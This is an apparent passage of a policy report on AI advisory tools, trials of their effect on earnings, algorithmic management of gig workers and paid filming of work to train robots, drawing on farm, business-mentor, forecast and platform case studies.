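In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) had experts review answers to nearly 12,000 questions to make the advice more specific. The experts corrected errors, added missing or local details, and excluded any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or left out required safety instructions. The researchers split the reviewed answers into single facts, about nine per answer, and trained a model on them. A second model then turned the facts into a friendly reply.

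The training raised the share of the experts' facts that GPT-4o Mini included from 26 to 50 percent, or from two or three of the nine facts for a typical question to four or five. But the share of the model's statements that matched the experts' list fell from 64 to 53 percent. An unmatched statement may be wrong, or it may be true but missing from the list. Singh and colleagues accept this trade-off because they consider a missing safety step more dangerous than a slightly inaccurate extra statement. That is reasonable for most advice but not for doses, where leaving out a number is safer than guessing it.

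On 200 pesticide questions, the specially trained system contradicted the experts about three times, while ordinary models did so about six times. The difference could easily be due to chance. If the specially trained system's rate of 1.4 percent held, 10,000 pesticide questions would still produce about 140 contradictions. A randomised trial in the AEA RCT Registry is designed to answer the separate question of whether better information raises farmers' incomes.

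### Languages and dialects

AVA's Zambian pilot worked only in English, which about 2 percent of Zambians speak as their first language. Viamo chose Zambia partly because many of its existing callers spoke English. Deshpande reports that good speech technology exists for only a few languages, and that this has delayed AVA's expansion. For text, the World Bank finds that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, and that models trained on Latin scripts tend to break words in other scripts into fragments that lose meaning.

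Speech recognition software can misunderstand a question even when it gets most words right. Suppose an answer depends on three words: the crop, the pest and the chemical. If the software recognises 95 percent of words correctly, and errors are independent, it gets all three right 86 percent of the time. If a regional accent reduces its accuracy to 85 percent, the figure falls to 61 percent. When the software mishears the crop's name, the system may give a fluent answer about the wrong crop.

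IndiaAI's *FarmerChat* describes one remedy, tuning speech recognition to local accents. A cheaper safeguard is to repeat the question to the caller before answering. Builders should also record a few hundred real questions from men and women of different ages in each district and count how often the transcript gets the crop and the problem right, because an average for "Hindi" or "Swahili" can hide a district where the tool hardly works. It is also worth retesting whether translation through English still gives better answers, since Farmer.Chat's team tested this with models from 2024 or earlier.

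### Passing hard questions to a person

Farmer.Chat's unanswered questions can be used to estimate how much human help a service might need. Of these questions, 66 percent were about farming but had no answer in the library, 11 percent were about crops or livestock that the service didn't cover, and 23 percent weren't about farming. A service with 1,000 questions a day and the same failure rate would leave about 190 farming questions unanswered. If each took ten minutes to answer, they would require 32 hours of work a day, or four agronomists working full time.

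Experts should have fewer questions to answer if each of their answers goes into the library for the next farmer who asks. Digital Green found that about 20 percent of question types made up 70 percent of the volume, so filling the most common gaps first helps quickly. Questions about poisoning, dying animals or unusual doses should always go to a person. On a call, the tool can transfer the farmer or arrange a callback. Viamo's *Voice AI at population scale* now lists both among AVA's features.

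Farmer.Chat's most satisfied users included lead farmers, who each advise 15 to 30 neighbours. Farmers without smartphones can benefit from the tool through them, but a lead farmer who repeats a bad answer spreads it to the whole group.

### Women, shared phones and co-design

Women made up 59 percent of AVA's users in Zambia and about 46 percent of Farmer.Chat's in Kenya. Phone sharing makes these figures uncertain, especially for AVA, where callers report their own sex and age when they first use the line. Some women and older farmers in the Kenyan studies had no smartphone. CGAP's *Beyond Chat* reports that women who used Farmer.Chat in Kenya, India and Nigeria sent slightly more messages than men, an average of 11.4 compared with 9.8. This suggests that lack of access holds women back more than lack of interest, though the women who overcame the obstacles may have been unusually keen.

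Data costs are one obstacle that developers can remove. In Kenya, Digital Green arranged with the mobile operator Safaricom for people to use Farmer.Chat without paying for data.

People who share a phone may need privacy from each other and separate advice. Some AVA callers valued being able to ask about health without anyone in the household knowing, which a chat history would make harder. AVA also builds a profile of repeat callers. If the profile is tied to the phone number, a wife asking about her chickens could get advice based on her husband's maize crop. The tool should ask who is calling or start afresh each time.

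In early 2024, Farmer.Chat's team held 14 focus groups with 199 people, followed by discussions with 20 women lead farmers, interviews, and tests in which researchers watched people use the service. Farmers wanted simpler words and less arithmetic. Many trusted advice only after trying it on a small part of their land. Farmers also struggled to phrase follow-up questions, so the team added suggested questions they could tap. These made up over 45 percent of interactions at busy times. Short training videos helped people find new features.

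But these studies began three months after launch, and the main focus groups included only people who sent at least two questions a week. The findings could help improve the tool for regular users but revealed little about why others had given up. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes a newer round of tests in India and Kenya that pays particular attention to women, young people and underserved farmers. Fuller co-design would let workers help choose the task the tool is built for. For example, a team could ask 20 tailors which mistakes cost them money last month before building anything.

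### Tools for other trades

None of the five applications in the World Bank's table of small AI is for a mason, mechanic, tailor or cleaner. They cover farming, health, education and general advice. Some tools for other trades do exist:

- In construction, the charity Build Change worked with IBM on ISAC-SIMO, an open-source tool that checks photographs of building elements such as masonry walls. A mason could use it to catch a fault before plaster covers it.
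- In repair, the American company iFixit launched an assistant called FixBot in late 2025 that draws on the company's library of repair guides.
- For traders and other small businesses, economists led by Nicholas Otis tested an adviser in Kenya that used GPT-4 and answered on WhatsApp.

There is little evidence that informal masons and repairers regularly use such tools. The farm services suggest what adapting them would take. A mechanic in Kampala needs wiring diagrams for the motorcycles people ride there, including old and modified ones, and somebody has to collect and check those diagrams. A tool for domestic workers would need local product names and clear warnings about mixing cleaning chemicals. It should also work on a phone the employer doesn't control.

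### What it costs each month

The table below estimates the cost of one question to a service like Farmer.Chat, using OpenAI's and Google's 2025 list prices for common speech, translation and language models. The question lasts 20 seconds and the answer is about 900 characters. The other figures are assumptions: a toll-free call lasts two minutes and costs the service 2 cents a minute, and an agronomist earning $3 an hour spends ten minutes on one in every 20 questions.

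| Cost per question, in US cents | Phone call | Voice note in an app | Text, without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising speech | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Translating both ways | 2.4 | 2.4 | – |
| Finding and writing the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reading the answer aloud | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
| Toll-free call | 4.0 | – | – |
| Agronomist's time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 10.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| Monthly total for five questions | 53 | 33 | 13 |

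Five questions a month is close to what the most active third of Farmer.Chat's Kenyan users asked. The service also needs staff to update documents, test answers and fix software. If they cost $15,000 a month, that adds 15 cents per user when there are 100,000 active users, bringing the total by phone to 68 cents. With 3,000 users, it adds $5 and brings the total to $5.53. A pilot can therefore make a service look too expensive even if it would be cheap at full scale.

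The language model is the smallest part of the cost of a phone question. Singh and colleagues (2026) report that a specially trained small model costs 85 percent less than GPT-4, but on these figures the saving would cut the total by only about 5 percent. Cheaper calls, or fewer questions that need an agronomist, would save far more. If one farming question in five needed an agronomist, as Farmer.Chat's early failure rate implies, the agronomist's time would cost nearly 10 cents per question.

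Published costs of farm advice can be hard to compare. The World Bank puts in-person advice at $30 to $35 per farmer a year, while Singh and colleagues (2024) give $35 as the cost of getting one farmer to adopt one practice. IndiaAI describes delivering FarmerChat for less than $1 per user both as a goal and as already achieved. Buyers should ask whether a figure is per question, per year or per adopted practice, and whether it includes staff costs.

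### Who pays after the grant

Every question adds to AVA's costs, so frequent callers cost more to serve. Callers in Zambia get ten free calls a month and pay a small charge after that. Much of Viamo's money comes from donors and aid agencies, and the US government shut down one of them, USAID, in 2025. Viamo worked in 25 core countries in 2024, and its 2025 impact report lists 20 active platforms, though the two counts may not measure the same thing.

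Farmers and traders with little money may never pay enough to cover a tool's costs, even if it is worth far more to them than it costs to run. Companies that sell seed or pesticide might pay instead, but they would have a reason to steer the advice towards their products. Funders can also underestimate development costs. In *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly*, Alonge (2026) complains of grant-makers who hear "small AI" and assume that $500,000 will build it. This is an opinion piece, but the arithmetic above supports its broader point, since paying people costs far more than running the model.

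The developers of Ama Krushi, a phone advice service for farmers in the Indian state of Odisha, agreed from the start to build it, run it and then hand it over to the state government, which took full ownership in 2022. It served about 3 million farmers then and has since grown to more than 7 million, according to the World Bank. Its advice has cost as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, partly because one recording can serve thousands of people. A ministry could send recorded advice to everyone and pay for live AI answers only when a farmer's problem is unusual.

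## Testing whether a tool raises workers' earnings

A cheap service with millions of users, such as Ama Krushi, may or may not leave workers better off. To find out, researchers have to compare what workers earn with the tool to what they would have earned without it.

### What to measure

Kisan e-Mitra, an Indian government chatbot, handled about 2.7 million queries on a cash support scheme in 186 days. The World Bank cites it as an example of the volume of questions that farmers send to chatbots, which the Bank calls "even more telling". The queries show that farmers will ask a chatbot about their payments, but they do not measure harvests or income.

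Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, because a user can like a confident answer without knowing what would have happened if she had ignored it. Accurate answers can also fail to help, as when a farmer learns the right fertiliser dose but can't afford the fertiliser.

The outcomes below are harder to collect but closer to what workers care about. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | What a trial could miss without it |
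|---|---|
| Profit | A discount raises a stall's sales by 10 percent but lowers its profit |
| Hours | A trader's weekly profit rises from $30 to $33, but she works 60 hours instead of 50, so she earns 55 cents an hour instead of 60 |
| Yields, with input costs | A farmer harvests $40 more maize after buying $50 more fertiliser |
| Income swings | Average monthly income rises from $100 to $105, but the worst month falls from $80 to $40 |
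| Losses from bad advice | One user in 200 loses a $300 cow, which lowers the average by only $1.50 |

Testing a tool requires a fair comparison as well as a good outcome measure. Farmers who used Virtual Agronomist, an AI advice service in seven African countries, had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't. The World Bank warns that the users may have been better farmers to begin with. If people who already harvest 1.5 tonnes sign up and people who harvest 1 tonne don't, users will have 1.5 times the yield even if the tool does nothing. Comparing the same farmers before and after they adopt the tool can also mislead, because good rain or higher crop prices can raise profits. Random assignment deals with both problems because chance alone decides who gets the tool.

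### An AI business mentor in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and kept those who completed three surveys over three months. They assigned 322 owners to receive an AI mentor and 318 to a comparison group, balancing the groups by gender and past performance.

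The mentor was GPT-4, which owners reached through WhatsApp. The researchers instructed it to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms, for example by suggesting that an owner looking for money try family, friends or a *chama* (an informal savings group) instead of venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more detail on one. The comparison group received a business guide from the ILO, which made it less likely that one group would report better results just because the researchers had given it something. Only one participant mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business.

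Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed owners four more times about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit, and 97 percent of owners completed all four surveys. The researchers combined the answers into one index. On average, the mentor raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Relative to the comparison group's monthly profits, that interval runs very roughly from a 7 percent decrease to a 17 percent increase. The trial found no clear average effect, but it couldn't rule out a useful gain of 10 percent.

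The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10 percent worse because of the mentor, while those above the median "may have benefited by over 15%". The evidence for the loss is stronger, and the gain could more easily be due to chance.

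Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a difference between groups by chance. Otis and colleagues had registered the split by past performance in advance, along with splits by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed a clear difference. The difference by past performance remained statistically significant after they adjusted for testing all three splits.

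The participants were not typical informal workers. Their median age was 26, and just over half had completed college. According to the appendix by Otis and colleagues, about 3 percent were tailors, 2 percent worked in transport and 2 percent in construction, roughly 45 people in all. It is unclear how new AI was to the participants. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80 percent had never used generative AI, but the appendix reports that 36 percent used ChatGPT at least once a week.

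### Why similar advice had opposite results

Weaker and stronger owners asked the mentor about similar topics and received similar suggestions, about two dozen each on average. Weaker owners sent slightly more messages (18.6 compared with 15.5), so usage figures would not have shown that the tool was harming them.

Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the mentor mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners made changes more specific to their businesses. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

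A mentor that suggests lower prices without accounting for what the goods cost the shopkeeper can easily give bad advice. A shopkeeper who buys a loaf for 40 shillings and sells it for 50 makes 10 shillings. If she cuts the price by 10 percent, to 45, she makes 5, so she has to sell twice as many loaves to earn the same profit.

Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at choosing and applying suggestions. This is plausible, but they reached it by exploring the text of messages and surveys after seeing the results. The questions they had planned in advance, about topics such as management and innovation, showed no clear changes that would explain why results differed between stronger and weaker owners. Money could also be part of the reason. Owners have to pay for gaming accessories up front but not for a discount, so an owner with good judgement and no cash might still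 choose the discount. A new trial could separate these explanations by giving some owners help with choosing advice and others a small grant.

The Kenyan findings are an early result, from a 2023 model and two months of follow-up. A newer model might ask about costs before suggesting a discount, although the owner would still have to decide what to do. Trials now under way should help:

- In Kampala, Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered a trial of a customised AI mentor with 332 business owners. It runs until the end of 2027.
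- In Tanzania, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action is working with Viamo on a randomised pilot of voice-based training and an AI voice assistant for women entrepreneurs.
- A trial registered as *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (2025) tests a short online course that introduces generative AI and teaches marketing, stock management and other business practices.

### Route advice for taxi drivers

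In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied Japanese taxi drivers who used software that suggests routes where it predicts high demand. The software reduced the time spent looking for passengers only for less-skilled drivers, and it narrowed the productivity gap between them and skilled drivers by 14 percent.

In a preliminary 2021 draft, Kanazawa and colleagues estimated that the tool cut search time by a modest 5 percent on average. For a driver who searches for eight minutes and then drives a passenger for twelve, that would save 24 seconds in a 20-minute cycle, enough for about 2 percent more rides.

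The software did one narrow task, suggesting a route, which skilled drivers could already do well. A driver only had to follow the route and would soon know whether it had worked, while a Kenyan shop owner had to choose among many suggestions and might wait weeks to see the result. Narrow tools are therefore a safer first choice for less experienced workers, though two studies in such different settings can't establish a general rule.

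The taxi result may not hold for drivers in poorer countries. A motorcycle taxi rider who waits at a fixed stand, or gets his orders from an app, spends little time cruising for passengers. Demand predictions also need detailed records of past trips, which informal taxi drivers rarely keep. If hundreds of drivers receive the same prediction, they will all go to the same station and compete for the same passengers.

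Drivers also have to use the tool. The University of Tokyo reports that many less-skilled drivers didn't, even though they had the most to gain.

### Weather forecasts and farm advice

A farmer who knows when the rains will start can decide how much land to plant and whether a valuable crop is worth the risk. The best evidence on the value of such a forecast comes from *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025), which randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, to receive a monsoon forecast, an offer of insurance or neither. The forecast came about 40 days before the rains and predicted an average start date.

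Farmers' responses to the forecast depended on what they had expected. For those who had expected early rain, and so a longer season, the forecast was bad news, and they planted 22 percent less land than similar farmers who didn't receive it. Those who had expected late rain spent 31 percent more on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs. These reactions were sensible, but farm profits didn't clearly rise in any group, partly because of floods in July. More than half the farmers reported losses from flooding or storms.

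Forecasts raised food consumption by 7 percent, or 87 cents a month for each household member. That result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing five measures of well-being, though an index combining all five improved slightly. Net savings rose by an average of $184, but the confidence interval ranged from a fall of about $100 to a rise of about $470.

The World Bank's claim about Telangana is much stronger. According to IANS's *Agriculture to health, India reaps AI gains* (2026), the Bank credits an AI forecasting system there with raising some farmers' spending by up to a third and giving others net savings of up to $560. These figures appear to come from an earlier version of the same trial. If so, they need three corrections:

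- The forecast was probably not AI in the sense readers will assume. In the 2024 version, *Long-Range Forecasts As Climate Adaptation*, the researchers describe a statistical method that identifies a tipping point in the weather.
- "Net savings" in the trial means savings minus debt. It rose among farmers who got bad news largely because they owed less, and their farm profits fell. A $560 rise in net savings is therefore not $560 of extra income.
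- "Up to" describes the group with the largest change, and the average in the 2025 version is about a third as large.

The University of Chicago, where several of the researchers work, says its research found that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes. If that claim refers to the Telangana trial, the 2025 results for farm and business profits don't support it.

AI forecasts have since reached far more people. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers by text message. A University of Chicago team helped choose the method and combined AI models from Google and the European weather centre with historical rainfall records. According to Precision Development, a partner in the programme, the forecasts correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress. The economist Michael Kremer estimates that the forecasts are likely to bring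 farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends.

That estimate is a projection. The study behind the choice of models, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), measured how well they predicted the monsoon, not what farmers earned. So there is good evidence that AI forecasts are accurate, but the evidence on earnings is mixed and comes from an older kind of forecast. The case for sending AI forecasts is still strong, because a text message costs very little.

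The evidence on farm advice has similar gaps. The World Bank reports that wheat yields rose 38 percent among Ethiopian farmers who received fertiliser recommendations for their own plots, but higher yields don't necessarily mean higher profits. A randomised evaluation of the farm advice service Ama Krushi in 2025 found better harvests, fewer severe crop losses, and benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The service began with recorded advice and added AI later, and the Bank doesn't specify which version the evaluation covered.

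High benefit-cost ratios can also come from small gains. If Ama Krushi costs 15 cents per farmer a year, a ratio between 9 and 15 means benefits of about $1.35 to $2.25 per farmer a year. That is an excellent use of public money, but it won't noticeably change a family's income.

### How many people a trial needs

Small-business profits vary so much that most pilots are too small to detect a realistic gain. In a simple trial with two equal groups, the number of people each group needs is:

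n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect when there is none to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, which is called its power.

Economists often use the logarithm of profit, because a change of 0.1 in the log is roughly a 10 percent change in profit. Suppose log profits have a standard deviation of 1, which means a trader one standard deviation above the middle earns about 2.7 times as much as the middle trader. Detecting a 10 percent change then takes 2 × 7.85 × 1 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a 5 percent change takes four times as many.

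A baseline survey reduces this number because past profits help predict later ones. If the correlation between the two surveys is ρ, researchers can multiply the sample by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, the trial needs about 1,180 people per group instead of 1,570. Repeated surveys help further by averaging out good and bad weeks. With m surveys before the tool arrives and r afterwards, the multiplier is:

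(1 + (r − 1)ρ) ÷ r − mρ² ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The next table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between any two surveys of the same person.

| Surveys before | Surveys after | People per group | Interviews in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,180 | 4,700 |
| 0 | 4 | 980 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 4 | 590 | 5,900 |
| 3 | 4 | 390 | 5,500 |

A baseline survey therefore means a study needs fewer participants, though not always fewer interviews. It is most useful when recruiting people or giving them the tool is expensive. It also lets researchers see whether the tool affects weaker and stronger businesses differently, which the Kenyan team couldn't have done without one.

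A pilot with 100 people per group and no baseline could reliably detect only gains of about 50 percent or more. Few tools will raise earnings that much, so an unclear result from such a pilot gives little evidence about whether the tool works. Even the Ugandan trial, with 166 people per group, could reliably detect only gains of about 20 percent or more under these assumptions if it had one baseline survey and four follow-ups.

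Low use increases the sample a trial needs. If only half the people offered a tool open it, a 10 percent gain among users becomes a 5 percent gain across the group, and the required sample rises from 1,570 to about 6,300. Comparing only the users with everyone who was not offered the tool would reintroduce the selection problem that random assignment removes. In Kenya, 85 percent of owners used the mentor at least once, which is unusually high for a new tool. Testing whether two halves of the sample respond differently also takes about four times as many people as testing for an average effect of the same size.

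However, analysing the log of profit excludes anyone whose profit was zero or negative, and bad advice may have hurt those people most. Otis and colleagues analysed profits and revenue in shillings and capped extreme values, which kept owners with no profit in the results.

A charity that can afford only 200 participants should probably not try to measure earnings. It could instead measure a more direct result, such as how often mechanics buy the wrong part, and check closely whether the tool gives harmful advice. Charities testing similar tools could also use the same survey questions and combine their data.

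### Competitors who don't have the tool

Suppose a market has 20 similar stalls and five get an AI adviser. Each of the five earns $10 more a week, or $50 in total, but $40 of that comes from customers who used to buy from the other 15 stalls. Those stalls lose about $2.70 each. A trial that compared the two groups would show a gain of about $12.70 per stall, because the other stalls' losses widen the gap, while the average gain across all 20 stalls is 50 cents.

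To measure how a tool affects traders who don't have it, researchers can randomise in two stages. They first choose at random which towns will get the tool, and then which traders within those towns. They can then compare traders without the tool in the chosen towns with traders in towns where nobody has it. If the first group earns less, the tool is probably moving income from one trader to another.

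This design needs more people, because traders in the same town share customers and bad weeks. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (k − 1) × c, where k is the number of traders surveyed per town and c is the correlation between their profits. With 20 traders per town and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 1,570 to about 3,060 people per group, spread over 153 towns.

The existing trials only partly address the problem. Otis and colleagues report that spillovers between participants don't explain their results, but this doesn't show what happened to rival shops outside the trial. In Telangana, Burlig and colleagues surveyed farmers who hadn't received the forecast but lived in villages where others had. They found no sign that the information had spread, but they couldn't rule out effects on prices. Price effects matter more when 38 million farmers receive a forecast,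 because if many of them respond by planting more cotton, its price may fall for all growers.

### When to expand, change or stop

A funder should decide before the trial which results would lead it to expand the tool. Otherwise it will be tempted after the trial to pick whichever figure looks best.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Earnings rise by more than the tool costs, weaker workers don't lose, and competitors' sales hold up | Expand |
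| Some workers gain and others lose | Change the tool for those who lose, and test it again |
| Few people use it | Find out why before paying for a trial of earnings |
| The results fit both a useful gain and a serious loss | Collect more data before expanding |
| The advice causes serious losses that changes don't fix, or the largest plausible gain is below the cost | Stop |

Very cheap tools need a different standard of proof. The phone advice service costed in the previous section would cover its 68-cent cost if it raised the income of a trader earning $60 a month by about 1 percent, but detecting a change that small with a single survey would take about 157,000 people per group. For a weather text that can do little harm, a ministry can reasonably rely on evidence that the forecast is accurate and that farmers act on it. A tool that advises people to borrow, cut prices or use pesticides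 should meet a higher standard, however little it costs.

The version of the Kenyan mentor that the researchers tested belongs in the second row. They suggest giving the AI more information about each business, adding checklists and warnings about tactics that reduce profit margins, and referring important decisions to a person. Before recommending a discount, for example, the mentor could ask what an item costs and calculate how many more the owner would have to sell to make up for the lower price. The next trial should be large enough to show whether weaker owners still lose money.

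Models now change faster than researchers can finish a trial, so a good result may be for a version that no longer exists. A programme that can't enrol everyone at once can deal with this by letting people join in random order. Those still waiting are a comparison group for those using the current version, and everyone gets the tool eventually.

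## Setting rules for apps that manage workers and for filming them at work

Unlike a trader who gets advice from a chatbot, a delivery rider can't ignore the app that decides which orders he gets. Such apps rely on algorithmic management. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people work through apps, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A newer and much smaller group wears cameras at work so that companies can train robots on their movements. Governments have started to write rules for the apps, and some could also help the workers who wear cameras.

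### How an app manages a rider

A typical food delivery goes like this:

1. A customer orders a meal. Software predicts when it will be ready and picks a rider, usually by distance and often by past behaviour too.
2. The rider sees a fare and has a few seconds to accept or decline. An hour earlier, the app may have offered a different fare for the same trip.
3. His phone reports his location throughout. The software records how quickly he responds, how often he declines or cancels, and how he drives.
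4. The customer rates him. The app uses his ratings and record to place him in a category, and riders in higher categories get first call on the work.
5. If his rating falls below a threshold, or the software suspects fraud, the app blocks his account, sometimes before any person has looked at the case.

The World Bank reports that Uber uses software of this kind to manage about 9 million drivers. Uber can see every driver's trips, but a driver can see only his own, and he doesn't know how the software set his fare or why it offered him a particular ride. If he stops getting requests one day, he can't tell whether customers stayed at home, the company signed up more drivers, or the software moved him down the queue because he declined a long trip.

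Drivers could work out some of this by pooling their records. If 50 of them compared the trips they were offered over a week, they could see whether work fell for everyone or only for those who had declined trips. But drivers usually can't reach each other through the app, so a union has to gather the records some other way.

Ratings can also penalize good work. Suppose an app closes accounts that average below 4.6 stars. If all of a rider's customers are satisfied but half give four stars instead of five, he averages 4.5 and loses his account.

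### What is left of a fare

Apps often pay per delivery, so riders are not paid for waiting and also cover their own fuel and repairs. In an invented example, a rider spends ten hours online and makes 15 deliveries at 80 cents each. Each delivery takes 24 minutes, so he spends six hours delivering and four waiting.

| | Left from the day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fares, over the 6 hours spent delivering | $12.00 | $2.00 |
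| Fares, over all 10 hours online | $12.00 | $1.20 |
| After fuel ($2.40) | $9.60 | $0.96 |
| After repairs ($0.80) and the motorcycle instalment ($1.20) | $7.60 | $0.76 |
| After phone, data and insurance ($0.40) | $7.20 | $0.72 |

A company could truthfully advertise $2 an hour for work that leaves the rider with 72 cents. The general rule is:

net hourly pay = fares per hour of delivering × share of online time spent delivering − costs per hour online

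Here that is $2.00 × 0.6 − $0.48.

A company that pays only for deliveries can sign up more riders at little cost, and customers then get their food sooner. If the extra riders cut this rider's deliveries from 15 to 12 a day, his fares fall by 20 percent. He saves some fuel and wear but still owes the instalment and the phone bill, so his net pay falls by 24 percent, to 54 cents an hour. Better matching would raise his hourly pay, to 80 cents if the software found him the same 15 deliveries in nine hours.

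A labour ministry that wants to measure platform pay should ask for workers' total time online and their costs. It should also ask about other apps they use, because a rider who waits for jobs on two at once would otherwise appear to work twice the hours.

### Grab's case for the apps

Grab runs ride-hailing and delivery apps across Southeast Asia, where 78 percent of workers are informal. Its chief executive, Anthony Tan (2026), argues that apps can raise informal workers' incomes without first making their jobs formal. His article, *AI and the Informal Economy*, appeared in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, and the results he cites are Grab's own figures.

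Average driver earnings per hour online rose by 5.5 percent in 2025, and Tan credits AI with finding drivers their next job sooner. Hours online are the right basis because they include waiting time. For the rider above, the same increase would raise gross pay from $1.20 to about $1.27 an hour and, if his costs stayed the same, net pay by 9 percent. A 14 percent rise in his costs would cancel the gain.

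An average can also rise without anyone earning more. If nine drivers earn $3 an hour and a tenth earns $1.40, the average goes up by 5.6 percent when the tenth quits. To show that matching raised pay, Grab would need to follow the same drivers over time and compare areas that got the new software with areas that didn't. Checking Tan's claim that Grab's AI assistant increased small merchants' sales by 15 percent would also require a fair comparison.

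Tan also wants regulators to judge success by how much workers' earnings vary, how many platforms they use and whether they can get credit, rather than by how many become formal. These measures are useful, but regulators should also track net hourly pay and how often platforms wrongly close accounts.

### Loans based on app earnings

Grab lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants in 2025, and 68 percent of the borrowers were getting formal credit for the first time. It uses AI to assess from their earnings and activity on the app whether they are likely to repay, and to set a limit. A rider without a payslip or bank history has few better ways to show a steady income. Grab deducts repayments in proportion to each day's income and considers relief case by case if a borrower's earnings stop. Tan reports that half of the drivers who borrowed said they had done so to avoid unlicensed lenders.

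The software may lend the rider more than he can comfortably repay. Suppose a lender takes 20 percent of his fares. On a normal day that is $2.40, a third of the $7.20 he has left after costs. On a day with half the deliveries, the deduction falls to $1.20, but his net earnings fall to $2.80, so the lender takes 43 percent of that. The repayments fall with his fares, but they take a larger share of what he lives on when business is bad.

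Automatic deductions also hide over-lending. When people send repayments themselves, it shows up as missed payments. In a 2018 survey by CGAP, a research group on finance for poor people, about half of the people in Kenya who had borrowed by phone had repaid late and 12 percent had defaulted. A company that takes its money before the driver is paid can have very few defaults while his family cuts back on food. The company may also be unaware that he has a loan from a rival app.

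A financial regulator should ask lenders what share of borrowers' net income goes on repayments, how many borrowers take a new loan to replace an old one, and whether they work longer hours after borrowing. It should also ask what happens to the debt when the company closes a worker's account, since the company owed the money may also be cutting off the income meant to repay it.

### Control without protection

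The World Bank criticises the apps for bringing some features of a formal job to informal work, such as close supervision and a record of every task, without the contract, social security and complaints procedure that usually come with them. It cites a Dutch court's finding that Uber's performance categories both reward and discipline drivers. Labour advocates think the Bank should draw a stronger conclusion. Truthdig's *AI Has a Labor Problem* (2026) argues that workers' experience in the gig economy gives reason to doubt the Bank's confidence in AI unless governments regulate it strongly.

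The Bank and its critics largely agree about what the apps do, but they differ over how far to trust the gains before rules exist. Grab deducts loan repayments from drivers' daily fares. A company that can do this could just as easily pay an insurance contribution or show a driver his net hourly pay, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for leaving these out.

### Filming work to train robots

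Robot developers want video of hands doing ordinary tasks, and companies in India pay people to record it. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a housewife in Chennai who straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes. She earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, per hour of video. The recording app sounds an alarm when it can't detect her hands.

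She sends the recordings to Objectways, a data company with offices in India and the United States that lists Fortune 500 multinationals among its clients. Recordings can also pass through more companies. One Objectways subcontractor, Qanat Consulting Services, supplies about a dozen larger data firms and has 2,000 contributors, some of whom wear motion sensors on their wrists, hands and legs. A person who films her kitchen may never learn which company used the footage to train a robot.

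For many contributors this is welcome money. Sriramyachandra's rate is about four times the hourly minimum wage for garment workers in Bangladesh, and it pays her for housework she would do anyway. But the rate covers only recorded time. If setting up, uploading and redoing rejected clips added 20 minutes to each hour of video, she would earn about 190 rupees per hour of work. Studio work is more like a factory job. Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate who calls the job "tolerable", films herself folding towels for about six hours a day, in some 90 four-minute videos.

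#### Consent on the factory floor

At a textile factory in Karur, AFP saw eight workers wearing Objectways cameras and smart glasses as they attached labels to caps and ironed cloth bags. Consent means less there than it does for Sriramyachandra, who can take the phone off in her kitchen, because a factory worker who refuses a camera may worry about losing her next shift. The footage also shows how fast she works and includes colleagues who never agreed to be filmed.

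A union or labour inspector could ask for a few conditions before filming starts. Workers should be able to refuse without losing shifts, and those who agree should be paid extra on top of their wages. The factory should have no access to the video to set targets or discipline anyone. Workers should also be told, in their own language, who will buy the recordings and why.

#### Who owns the recorded skill

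Copyright can protect a video but generally not the technique it shows. A tailor who films herself setting a sleeve will usually sign away the recording, and she never had exclusive rights to the method. Asking for the video to be deleted may not help much either, because deletion doesn't remove what a robot has already learned from it.

Workers' main protection is therefore the price and terms they agree to before filming. A flat hourly fee pays them once for footage that many companies might use for years. One person who folds towels has little bargaining power, since the buyer can find thousands of others. Skilled tailors are scarcer, and an association of them could license its members' recordings for a fixed period and charge again whenever a data company resells the recordings.

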